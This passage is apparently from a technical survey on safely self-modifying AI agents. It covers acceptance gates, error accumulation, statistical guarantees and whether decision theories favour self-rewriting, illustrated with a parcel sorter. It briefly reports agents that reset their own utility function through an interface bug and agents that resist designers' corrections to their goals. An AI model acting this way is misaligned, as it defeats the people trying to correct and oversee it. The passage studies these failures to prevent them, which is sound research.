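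A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones, which is called *self-trust*. Suppose the market prices the claim "The new planner always keeps to its time limit" on the condition that the claim's price next year will be above 80 cents. Today's conditional price should be at least about 80 cents. If it were 60, a trader could buy today, sell next year at a profit, and do the same with other claims. The inductor can defer to next year's price without predicting it, in the spirit of the Vingean principle. It also avoids the trouble that Löb's theorem causes for proofs, because it treats its later beliefs as better informed without assuming they are always true.

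This trust covers the same algorithm after it has run for longer and seen more theorems. It does not automatically cover a successor that sets prices differently, which is what matters when an agent rewrites its own reasoning. It also does not guarantee sensible prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if someone set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor as long as it behaved normally on all other days. The guarantee therefore does not help the sorter if it decides on day 23 whether to replace its planner.

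The algorithm is also very slow. Arbital's *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* outlines how it combines the traders into one and searches each day for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, but the algorithm must still find a close approximation. With ten claims and prices in whole cents from 0 to 100, there are 101¹⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁰. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 3,500 years, and the market must handle more claims and traders over time.

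Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". They say it wastes resources and that their guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The algorithm also does not decide which claims are worth thinking about, so an agent using it would need another way to divide its computing time. Bounded rational inductive agents, a later design, apply a similar test to decision rules rather than beliefs.

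### Scoring a program by its descendants

In practice, systems that edit their own code need an estimate that takes less computation. After each round, they must choose which version to modify next, and they usually favour those that solve many programming problems. *Darwin Godel Machine* justifies this by arguing that self-modification is itself a programming task. But the descendants of a good problem solver may never improve, even when those of a weaker one do, so Wang and colleagues judge a version by how well its descendants perform.

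Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, takes the first part of its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about *clades*. A clade consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. What Wang and colleagues would like to know is how good the best agent in a clade will be when the search ends. They estimate this from the tests completed so far:

estimate = tests passed in the clade / all tests taken in the clade.

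Suppose agent A passes 4 of 10 tests, its child passes 6 of 10 and its grandchild passes 20 of 30. The estimate for A pools these results, giving 30/50, or 60%. Agent B passes 6 of 10, but its two children pass 4 and 2 of 10, so its estimate is 12/30, or 40%. A search that ranked agents by their own scores would modify B before A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to modify A.

The estimate is an average over the clade, but the aim is to find the clade's best agent. To bring the two closer, the system gives more tests to agents that have done well, so their results count for more. To choose which agent to modify, it draws a random number for each agent's clade and picks the agent with the highest number. The number tends to lie near the clade's success rate but varies more if the clade has had few tests. The system aims to have about N⁰·⁶ agents after N tests, or about 55 agents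 after 800 tests. Each agent then has fewer than 15 tests on average, so pooling the results within a clade makes the estimates less noisy.

Wang and colleagues tested how well the estimate correlates with the success rate of an agent's best descendant, not counting the agent itself. They excluded the agent's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant from the estimate, because otherwise it would partly be predicting itself. For comparison, they measured how well an agent's own test score correlated with the same target in the Darwin Gödel Machine and in Robeyns and colleagues' Self-Improving Coding Agent. They used Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, and 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

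| System and basis of its estimate | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (descendants' results) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (own score) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (own score) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

The weighted figures give more influence to estimates that rest on more tests. The descendants' results have the higher correlation in every column, but on SWE-bench Verified the unweighted lead over the Self-Improving Coding Agent is only 0.07. Each correlation also comes from the versions its own system produced, so some of the differences may be due to the versions rather than the estimates. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlations after the searches had finished, when the descendants already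 existed. A new agent has no descendants, so the estimate is least informative at the start of a lineage, when the system has only the agent's own results.

All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and each had a budget of 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 problems (56.67%) and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 (53.33%), a difference that could easily be chance. On Polyglot, where the first agent solved 20.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 30.5% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 27.1%.

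The difference in computing time was larger. On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, or 2.38 times as many. Both systems ran 800 tests, so the saving did not come from running fewer tests. Wang and colleagues expected their system to be faster because it starts a new task on each processor as soon as the last one finishes. The saving is therefore stronger evidence for better scheduling than for a better estimate. The CPU-hours also leave out language model fees, which are much of the expense of such experiments.

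Wang and colleagues prove that knowing the true prospects of every clade would be enough to make the same choices as a Gödel machine. Their theorem assumes that proofs take no computation, that every modification uses exactly one unit of the budget, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, and that only the final agent matters. These assumptions remove most of the computational demands that made Schmidhuber's machine hard to build. The theorem is a reason to try to estimate a clade's prospects, but it does not show how much computation a good estimate takes.

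### When the next modification is unlike the last

A record of past changes can mislead when the next change is of a different kind. Suppose the sorter has replaced its label reader 20 times, with a small gain each time, and now considers replacing its gate. Hibbard's agent would look for the model that best fits its history, and the simplest such model might predict another small gain from any new program. The history includes no gate changes that could contradict this prediction. A faulty gate could accept bad programs for months before the damage appeared in the achieved values.

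The history also leaves out the worst outcomes, because an agent can't record a modification that stops it from working altogether. Its memory contains only modifications that it kept working after, so its estimate of the danger will be too low. A search like the Huxley-Gödel Machine's avoids this problem by testing each version in a sandbox, so that it can record a crash and continue with another version. The sorter could test a label reader this way, but not a change whose effects only show up on the real belts.

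Improvements may also run out, but the clade estimate gives every test the same weight, whenever it took place. Suppose three successive agents in one lineage pass 4, 5 and 6 of 10 tests, while those in another pass 6, 5 and 4. Both lineages get an estimate of 50%, though the first is improving and the second is getting worse. An estimate that followed the trend would tell them apart, but it would need more tests, and it would be too high when a steady rise levelled off.

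In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, early results were sometimes misleading even when the agents did not change. Easy tests tend to finish first, so many agents seemed successful on their first ten tests and then did much worse. This effect had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but agents in the shorter runs had fewer than 15 on average. The Self-Improving Coding Agent had a different problem, which its earlier successes did not predict. It uses its whole growing history when it modifies itself, and after 360 tests on SWE-bench Verified its requests repeatedly became too long for the language model.

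Some evidence also suggests that gains carry over to new problems. In a longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its agent's success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the first and final agents on 207 problems from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that were not part of the search. The first agent solved 34.8% of them and the final agent 40.1%, so the improvement was not limited to the problems used to select the agent. But these were programming problems of the same general kind, so the results do not show whether the final agent would be better at a different job, such as writing a new gate.

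A logical inductor copes better with a pattern that breaks, because traders can profit from any mistake the market keeps making. But the criterion rules out a mistake only if traders can profit from it repeatedly and without limit. Suppose 100 updates to the planner have been safe, the market prices the safety of the next one at 99 cents, and that update wrecks the sorter's arm. A trader that bet against its safety would make 99 cents per share, once. That profit is limited, so the market could make this mistake and still be a logical inductor.

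## Keeping errors from growing over many modifications

A long series of slightly bad updates, none of which may stand out, can do as much harm as one update that wrecks the sorter's arm. This is because each version inherits the mistakes of the last and then chooses its own successor. Whether small errors build up depends on the kind of error and on how the gate tests each change.

### An agent that loses nothing

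In one ideal case, errors do not accumulate. Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification is harmless (Theorem 16) for an agent that foresees what its successors would do and judges outcomes by its present utility function. If the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later chooses as its successor will also act optimally.

The proof works one step at a time. If a successor would act badly after some percept, naming it has a lower expected utility than keeping the present policy, because every percept in the model has a positive probability. An optimal policy therefore names only successors that act optimally at the next step, and the same argument then applies to them. The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches, and a successor may have terrible instructions for other situations.

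Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that fail one of the two conditions. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so its best move is to install a utility function that assigns 1 to everything (Theorem 14). Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that resets its own utility function. A hedonistic sorter with a discount factor of 0.9 would do the same and expect the maximum total utility of 10, regardless of where the parcels went. The ignorant agent fails the other condition because it does not foresee what its successors will do (Theorem 15).

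The realistic agent's caution also preserves its designers' mistakes. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct that function. It may also remove any rule that makes it act randomly on occasion, because random acts typically lower its expected utility. Kim and Lee's agent needs such a rule to discover when its forecasts are wrong.

### Small faults in the agent itself

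No real agent chooses perfectly or knows everything about its surroundings. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model but allow the agent four kinds of fault:

- *Imperfect optimisation*: the agent's choice may be worth up to ε less than the best one, counting all discounted future utility.
- *A wrong utility function*: the agent's score for any step may be off by up to ε.
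- *Wrong beliefs*: the probability it gives to any set of next percepts may be off by up to ε.
- *A wrong discount factor*: the agent cares less about the future than it should.

The loss at step t is measured from that step onward and is not discounted back to the start. Only imperfect optimisation can make this loss grow.

Suppose the agent's successors will make mistakes that cost δ, counted from step t. At step 1, the agent discounts that loss to γᵗ⁻¹δ, where γ is the discount factor. It may overlook anything worth up to ε, so it may accept any δ up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹. Nobody can lose more than the total utility available, which is 1/(1 − γ), so the worst case (Theorem 7) is

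min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this loss doubles every 69 steps and reaches its ceiling of 100 after about 920. With γ = 0.9, it doubles about every seven steps and reaches its ceiling of 10 after about 67. At one parcel every ten seconds, the loss reaches its ceiling in about two and a half hours in the first case and about 11 minutes in the second.

For example, suppose γ is 0.99 and the sorter's chain of successors puts the first 917 parcels on the correct belt and every later parcel on the wrong one. Measured from the start, the discounted loss is just under 0.01, so the sorter may overlook it. Measured from parcel 918, the loss is all of the remaining value.

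A sorter with one fixed policy could follow the same schedule, so the decline does not require self-modification. Tětek and colleagues have in mind a comparison with a fixed agent that stays within ε of the best choice in every situation, whereas the self-modifying agent only has to meet that standard at the start. If each successor also had to come within 0.01 of the best, measured from its own first step, the loss would never exceed 0.01.

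Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent declines this fast. They look for guarantees, so they consider the worst errors that the limit ε allows and leave random errors to future work. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent from outside. But the formula averages over percepts, so it can understate the loss in a particular case. An agent with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 may choose a successor that fails completely after a percept that has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring. If that percept comes first, the agent loses almost everything at once.

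The growth comes entirely from discounting. If designers care very little about next week's parcels, the growth matters little to them, since the loss as seen from the start never exceeds ε. But they may have chosen a low discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case, they still care about later losses. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 lets the sorter plan over a much shorter period, but the worst case arrives 14 times sooner.

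An agent that optimises perfectly with slightly wrong knowledge does not decline in this way. Everitt and colleagues' theorem shows that it never picks a successor that is worse by its own standards, so its later versions are no further from the truth than the first. If its utility function has an error of ε, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in utility, however many times it rewrites itself. When ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, that is 2 out of 100.

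Wrong beliefs can still lose an agent many points from the start. Suppose a single jam stops the sorter for good. Lowering the arm slowly never causes a jam and lowering it fast causes one for 2% of parcels, but the sorter believes the risk is 1% either way. It may then always lower the arm fast, which gives it an expected score of about 33 points out of 100 when γ = 0.99. The wrong discount factor can do even more damage. A sorter that uses 0.9 would rather get the next seven parcels right and all later ones wrong than get those seven wrong and all later ones right, because it values the first plan at 5.2 and the second at 4.8. If the correct factor is 0.99, the plans are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

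### Losses beyond the time limit

A gate that measures the wrong thing can let an agent get worse even if the gate makes no mistakes. Moser and colleagues prove this for gates that use the bounded score (Proposition 2).

Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but always just after the time limit. Its true score is 10 and its bounded score is 0. The first update makes the program solve one task quickly and give a wrong answer on another. The bounded score rises to 1, so the gate accepts the update, while the true score falls to 9. Each later update does the same to two more tasks, so after five updates the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. The bounded score has risen from 0 to 5, and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. This happens even though nobody tries to fool the gate and no program refers to itself.

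Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a larger time limit. In the example, doubling the limit would be enough to reveal the slow successes and show that they later disappear. If every tenth update gets an extra test with ten times the usual limit, the agent uses about twice as much computation on testing. It should compare the new program with the one that passed the previous long test, so that it can detect the combined effect of ten small losses and has an earlier program to restore.

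A longer limit doesn't solve the problem, since the same construction works for any announced limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the source of the proposals adapted to the schedule of long tests. The seriousness of the problem also depends on whether late answers are still useful. The sorter has ten seconds per parcel and a later answer is useless, so a test with a ten-second limit matches the real task. A two-second limit, set to shorten testing, might reward a reader for giving up on difficult labels.

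### An error budget for repeated tests

The gate can also make errors by chance when it tests only a sample. Suppose each trial gives a score between 0 and 1, the old program's average is known, and the gate accepts a new program if its average over n trials is at least as high. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, implies that a program whose expected score is lower by d passes with probability at most e^(−2nd²). The sorter needs about 600 trials to keep this bound to 0.05 when d is 0.05.

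If the sorter took that risk a thousand times, it might accept as many as 50 harmful programs. To keep the risk of accepting even one at 0.05, it can allow each test a risk of 0.00005, which takes about 1,980 trials. Cutting the risk by a factor of 1,000 takes only 3.3 times as many trials. But a thousand tests need 1.98 million new labels, which would take the sorter 229 days to collect at 8,640 parcels a day. If it also has to measure the old program's score on the same labels, the difference in scores can range from −1 to 1. This quadruples the number of trials, to about 2,400 for a single modification and 7,900 each for a thousand.

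This gate will miss many smaller losses. If the old program scores 0.5, a new one that scores 0.49 passes a test of 1,980 trials almost one time in five. After ten updates that each lose 0.01, the sorter scores 0.1 points less per parcel.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard by accepting a new program only on evidence that it is better than the old one. The evidence comes from a statistical test, which replaces Schmidhuber's proof. The designer chooses a total error budget, such as 0.05, and gives each test a share of it before that test's trials begin. A program that is no better than the old one passes a test with probability at most that test's share. The probability that any such program ever passes is therefore at most the total budget, even if later proposals depend on earlier results.

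If the designer knows there will be a thousand tests, each can get a thousandth of the budget. If the number of tests isn't known in advance, test k can get 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget, since the fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. With a budget of 0.05, the first test gets 0.025 and the thousandth gets about 0.00000005.

One of the tests that Wu and colleagues describe works like a series of bets. The gate starts with an imaginary dollar and, on each trial, bets a fixed fraction of its money, say half, that the new program will beat the old one. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, a loss halves it and a draw leaves it unchanged. If the new program is no better, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. The gate can check the total after every trial and stop as soon as it reaches that target. For a risk of α = 0.00005, the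 target is $20,000, which a program that won every trial would reach after 25 trials.

Most improvements are much less obvious. Wu and colleagues give a formula for tests with a fixed number of trials. Under this formula, about 7,200 trials are enough to give a program that is better by 0.05 an 80% chance of passing when the allowed risk is 0.05. Lowering the allowed risk to 0.00005 raises the number of trials to about 15,600.

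In their experiments, this caution reduced errors but required more comparisons or led to lower scores. In one experiment, a program adjusted how finely it divided an interval when calculating integrals, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A gate that tried each change on eight examples accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none and ended with slightly better settings, but it needed nearly nine times as many comparisons. A gate that allowed every test a 5% risk of error, with no overall budget, also made no errors and used fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine. In four artificial settings, the overall budget cut the proportion of runs with any error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and the gate with the budget finished with a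 lower score in all four settings.

Testing a change may still take little time compared with producing it. When Wu and colleagues applied their gate to an image classifier, each round of training took about 70 minutes and each test of 25,000 comparisons took about half a minute. The first new version was 11.9 percentage points better and passed. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but it showed no gain in the test and failed.

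A fixed budget also limits how many improvements an agent can make, unless later tests gather more evidence. Suppose no test result is more than 1,000 times as likely for a good program as for a useless one. The probability that a good program passes a test is then at most 1,000 times that test's share of the budget. With a total budget of 0.05, the agent can expect to accept at most 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 programs over its lifetime. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, which resembles the shrinking proof budgets of agents that trust their successors by proof.

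A designer who can tolerate some errors may prefer to limit the proportion of accepted updates that are bad. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this with a gate called TRUST, which allows a higher risk of error in each test as the number of accepted updates grows. If the gate spreads a budget of 0.05 evenly over 100 rounds, the allowed risk is 0.0005 for the first test and 0.005 for a test after nine acceptances. By the formula for catching a loss of 0.05, this increase reduces the number of trials needed per test from about 1,520 to 1,060.

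Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that edit their own prompts and tools, using two language models and three sets of questions and programming problems. When a gate accepted any update with a higher test score, 45.59% of the accepted updates brought no real improvement or made the agent worse. With TRUST, the figure was 2.78%, and the agents also ended with higher scores than under the other statistical gates. This standard suits prompts, which an agent can change back, better than it suits the sorter's arm, which a single bad update in a hundred may wreck.

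### Using the same tests again

All these trial counts assume that the test labels did not influence the program under test. The sorter may try many programs on one set of labels if it fixed the list beforehand. The guarantee fails once the sorter uses earlier results to propose later programs.

Suppose the sorter keeps 600 labels for testing, and its current reader gets 60 of them wrong. The first proposal reverses the reader's answer on label 1 and changes nothing else. The second does the same for label 2, and so on through all 600. The gate accepts a proposal whenever it raises the test score, so it accepts exactly the 60 that correct a mistake. The score rises from 90% to 100%, but the reader is no better on labels outside the test set. The proposer saw only the gate's decisions, never the correct answers.

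*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a condition under which reuse is safe. The condition depends on *capacity*, measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which a set of models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If each model answers "north" above its own cutoff postcode and "south" below it, the capacity is 1, because no such model can send the lower of two postcodes north and the higher one south. A reader with a table of 600 separate exceptions can produce any pattern on those 600 labels, so the capacity is at least 600.

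A set of models is *learnable* if, for any required accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to reach them, whatever distribution the examples come from. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove (Theorem 1) that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all models it could ever reach has bounded capacity. A large enough sample then gives a good estimate of every model's error at once. If capacity is unlimited, some model can fit any sample perfectly, however large, and still be wrong on other examples.

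Capacity must be limited across all the models an agent can reach, not just within each version. A set with one model has a capacity of zero, but an agent that can move from any single model to any other has unlimited capacity. In an example from the paper, a learner classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial and raises the degree whenever this increases its utility. Polynomials of degree up to d have a capacity of d + 1, so without a cap on the degree, the guarantee eventually no longer holds.

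The theorem applies a standard result of learning theory to the set of everything the agent can reach, and it yields a gate with two conditions. The new program has to beat the old one on the test data by more than the possible sampling error plus a fixed margin, and it has to belong to a set of limited capacity that the designer chose before seeing the data. With high probability, every accepted update then lowers the true error by at least the margin. If the error starts at 10%, the best model in the set has an error of 2% and the margin is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most eight updates, and it can use the same test data for all of them.

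This can save many labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 labels are enough to estimate one reader's error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and 88,000 are enough to do the same for every reader on a fixed list of a million. But an agent that writes its own code has far more options. Covering every program of up to one megabyte requires about 28 billion labels, which the sorter would need almost 9,000 years to collect.

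Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often do well on new data with far fewer examples than such bounds require. An agent that exceeds the cap may therefore keep improving, but without a guarantee that covers every distribution. The guarantee also requires that the data keep coming from the same distribution and that the agent cannot loosen its own gate. If the agent may edit the gate, each edit must also preserve the cap.

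Gao and colleagues correct for the reuse of tasks. Their gate draws tasks from a fixed pool and raises the standard for a new program in proportion to the chance that the next task is a repeat. The designer chooses the size of the correction. The guarantee holds only if repeated tasks make a bad program look better than it is by no more than this amount, and the designer would need fresh tasks to check that.

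## Which decision theories give an agent reason to rewrite itself

Even a reliable gate uses computation each time it evaluates a proposal, and some proposals come from the agent's own decision theory. If the theory recommends a different kind of agent, the agent has to find that program, check it and install it. Otherwise it has to foresee every situation in which its present rule would do badly and commit itself before the situation arises. The sorter needs nearly 28 hours of spare time for one trial on 10,000 labels, so a theory that never gave it reason to rewrite itself would save it a lot of computation.

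A design *tiles* if an agent of that design has no reason to rewrite itself into an agent of another design. The name comes from the way one tile repeats across a floor. Demski defines tiling in terms of trust, where an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self given the chance. Whether a design tiles therefore depends on which modifications the agent can make.

### What CDT recommends before and after a prediction

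Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday, and that the predictor will read its program on Tuesday. If the agent doesn't change its program, it will take both boxes, and the predictor will probably foresee this. It can then expect $11,000, compared with $990,000 if it rewrites itself to take only the opaque box. CDT recommends the rewrite because it comes before the prediction and helps cause it.

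The advice is different if the predictor read the program on Sunday. Nothing the agent does on Monday can change what she put in the box, so a rewrite that made the agent take only one box would lose it $1,000. CDT therefore recommends a successor that takes one box if the prediction depends on the rewritten program, and both boxes if the prediction came earlier. People who study the problem call this successor *son of CDT*.

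Son of CDT differs from a UDT agent. A UDT agent considers every place where its program or an equivalent one runs, including the predictor's model on Sunday, so it takes one box in both cases. The two also differ when they meet copies of themselves. Suppose someone copies a CDT agent on Sunday, and the copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma on Wednesday. Even if both rewrite themselves on Monday, neither rewrite affects the other copy, so both successors still defect. Two copies of a UDT agent would cooperate, because each takes into account that the other's program will return the same answer.

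A CDT agent can install one general rule on Monday instead of rewriting itself separately for each predictor. The rule is to respond to each later situation as the Monday agent would have chosen in advance. The agent then has to work out what that choice would have been each time, and the rule comes too late for anything that happened before Monday. If the agent instead commits itself case by case, it has to learn about each predictor in time and judge each rewrite separately.

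An EDT agent takes one box in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, so it has no need to rewrite itself there. But when both boxes are transparent, an EDT agent that sees the million will also take the extra $1,000. If it knows this before the prediction, it has the same reason as a CDT agent to change its program. Demski gives another example, in which an agent wants to enforce a contract by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. Once someone has broken the contract, carrying out the punishment only makes the agent worse off, so an agent that follows CDT or EDT won't do it. Such an agent might therefore wish it could bind itself beforehand.

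### Paying after the coin has landed

Counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, distinguishes UDT from both older theories. In Demski's version, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

Suppose the coin has landed heads. Paying now causes a loss of $10 and is evidence of nothing better, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. Before the toss, both would have calculated that a policy of paying is worth

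½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45.

Either agent would therefore spend up to $45 on a rewrite that made it pay, if it knew about the game before the coin toss. After the coin has landed heads, neither sees any reason to make the rewrite.

A UDT agent evaluates its response using its prior, in which both outcomes of the toss are still possible, so it pays even if it had never heard of Omega before the request. When the situation arises, it works out what it would have wanted to commit to, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself or list situations in advance.

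In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky says that an updateless agent does learn, since it reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted. The post's author agrees, and adds that such an agent may well decide to make a future action depend on what it finds out.

Demski uses a biased coin to show when this happens. Every bias is equally likely at first, and the agent sees some demonstration tosses before the one that counts. Let h be the probability of heads after those tosses. If Omega asks what the agent would do after exactly those tosses, paying is worthwhile if 100(1 − h) > 10h, or h < 10/11. After nine heads in nine tosses, the probability of another head is exactly 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses, it is 11/12, so a UDT agent refuses to pay.

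Now suppose Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the demonstrations it might have seen. Paying after ten heads then raises the agent's expected winnings in cases where the demonstration went differently. The coin is fair on average, so a UDT agent pays regardless of what it saw. In both versions, the agent uses the demonstration if and only if Omega uses it to predict the agent's choice.

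### The effective policy and a short proof

These examples suggest that UDT might tile, and Demski proves that it does under certain assumptions. Demski's theorems concern agents that maximise expected utility, whereas the Löbian obstacle affects agents that act on proofs. Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

The proofs need an exact definition of the effective policy. Suppose the sorter may face two observations, "start-up" and "smudged label". At start-up it can wait, or it can wait and rewrite its own response to a smudged label. Its policy is:

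- start-up: wait, and set the response to a smudged label to "south"
- smudged label: north

An onlooker would see the sorter wait and then put the parcel on the south belt. To describe this behaviour without any self-modification, Demski replaces the self-modifying action with a look-alike that leaves the program unchanged, and writes the forced response into the policy. The result is:

- start-up: wait
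- smudged label: south

In general, suppose that a policy π takes the self-modifying action a at observation o. Let mod(a) be the set of entries that a changes, and let â be its look-alike. The new policy then gives these responses:

- at o, it gives â
- at any observation o′ that a changes, it gives the response a′ listed for o′ in mod(a)
- at every other observation, it gives the same response as π

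If the new policy still contains a self-modifying action, the same operation removes it, and this repeats until none are left. The result is the effective policy, eff(π). Demski assumes that this process always ends and has only one possible result. The assumption excludes a pair of actions that keep reinstating each other. It also excludes two rewrites that set the same entry to different belts, because the result would depend on which came first.

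Demski's first theorem needs only one further assumption, *policy fairness*, which states that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Take any policy π that modifies itself. Its effective policy contains no self-modification, so there is nothing left to remove, and

eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).

π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy and, by policy fairness, the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies by their expected utility, so under it no self-modifying policy is strictly better than every policy without self-modification (Theorem 1). In the example, the sorter gains nothing by planning to rewrite "north" as "south", since it could have chosen "south" at the outset.

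Under the theorem, the agent may still modify itself when doing so makes no difference. The theorem also does not cover a rewrite whose only benefit is to save computing time.

Demski himself objects that the theorem leaves out the hard case. UDT 1.1 fixes its response to every observation in a single maximisation, so there is no separate later decision for it to trust. Rerunning the calculation at each decision does not change this, because every run covers all the decisions. Demski also considers it infeasible to build a powerful agent by choosing everything in "one big computation". The sorter, with two belts and 1,000 postcodes, would have to compare 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. A realistic agent does new work when it meets a new situation, and under the Vingean principle a theorem about trust must allow for that.

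### Trusting a decision that the agent has not yet made

UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time and is uncertain about the others, so it comes closer to the realistic case. But it can have a good reason to rewrite itself. Demski describes an agent that chooses between a red and a green button twice, and whose memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. Someone tells the agent which choice it is facing, so the two choices are responses to different observations.

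As in the earlier coin example, an agent that is confident its other choice will be red presses red. If it could press green the first time and force itself to press green the second time, it would get $10 for certain. It would therefore strictly prefer to modify itself, which in effect gives it the answer UDT 1.1 would have found.

Demski excludes such cases by assuming *policy coordination*. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of its responses must also look at least as good as the agent's own response when the agent considers them one at a time. The button example violates this because "always green" is the best policy, but green looks worse than red.

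If policy coordination and policy fairness hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action (Theorem 2). Suppose it did at some observation. By fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy, so by coordination, the effective policy's response at that observation looks at least as good as the self-modifying action. But that response is not a self-modification, so the agent did not strictly prefer to modify itself. Demski is unhappy with this theorem too, because the agent trusts itself only through a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

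A third theorem makes the agent reason about how it decides. Suppose the sorter chooses a belt speed at start-up and later has to grip a heavy parcel. The expected utilities are:

| | Firm grip | Light grip |
|---|---|---|
| Slow belt | 9 | 6 |
| Fast belt | 7 | 3 |

At start-up, the sorter could run the belt slowly and also rewrite its later response to "firm". For this theorem, Demski lets a rewrite change only one entry and does not let it force another rewrite. He also makes four assumptions:

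- *Fine-grained fairness*: the rewrite is worth the same as its look-alike together with the response that the rewrite would have forced. Here it is worth 9, the value of a slow belt and a firm grip.
- *Faith in joint argmax*: the sorter may describe its later grip only as "whichever grip belongs to the best pair", without knowing which one that is. It must still expect at least the value of the best pair, which is 9.
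- *Action coordination*: the sorter is certain that the grip from the best pair is also the grip that looks best when it considers the heavy parcel alone.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure*: the sorter is certain that it will pick the grip that looks best, though it need not know which grip this will be.

The proof combines these assumptions. By fine-grained fairness, the rewrite is worth no more than the best pair. By faith, the best pair is worth no more than a slow belt followed by "whichever grip belongs to the best pair". By the last two assumptions, that grip is the one the sorter will choose. So simply running the belt slowly is worth at least as much as the rewrite (Theorem 3).

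The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of faith. If the sorter thought there was only an 80% chance that it would later choose a firm grip, it would value a slow belt at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4, and the rewrite would look better by 0.6. Demski compares the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and calls it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. A real agent would usually have to do much of the later calculation to know how good its later choice will be.

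The proof also requires a probability distribution that can describe its own expectations. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a framework for this, but Demski notes that nobody could compute it in practice. Reflective oracles would not help either, according to the post *Seeking Collaborators*. They let an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, so a theorem based on them would not explain how to trust an agent without predicting it in detail. Demski calls all these results "mathematical sketches".

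Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), models actions more realistically. The earlier theorems treat self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known and certain. In the follow-up, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its computation. For example, even lowering the sorter's arm might knock a cable loose.

The "communication" in the title comes from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate with each other, as Demski recounts in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025). This might help with the two buttons, where the message "green" could make the second choice more predictable. Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he regards the finished paper as an incremental improvement.

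A practical version of UDT would also need a reasonable prior. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost arbitrary, and an updateless agent would judge its later actions by them. Demski would like the agent to use the results of later computation as the UDT agent used the demonstration tosses. Whenever updating on those results would be an advantage, the agent would act as if it had done so.

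What counts as an observation is unclear when an agent has only been thinking. Demski uses the full list of the agent's current beliefs, but a statement of that list would be far longer than any statement the inductor has assigned a probability to so far. An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat adds rules for such long statements. Demski conjectures that further rules of this kind would be enough for a tiling theorem, but has not proved this.

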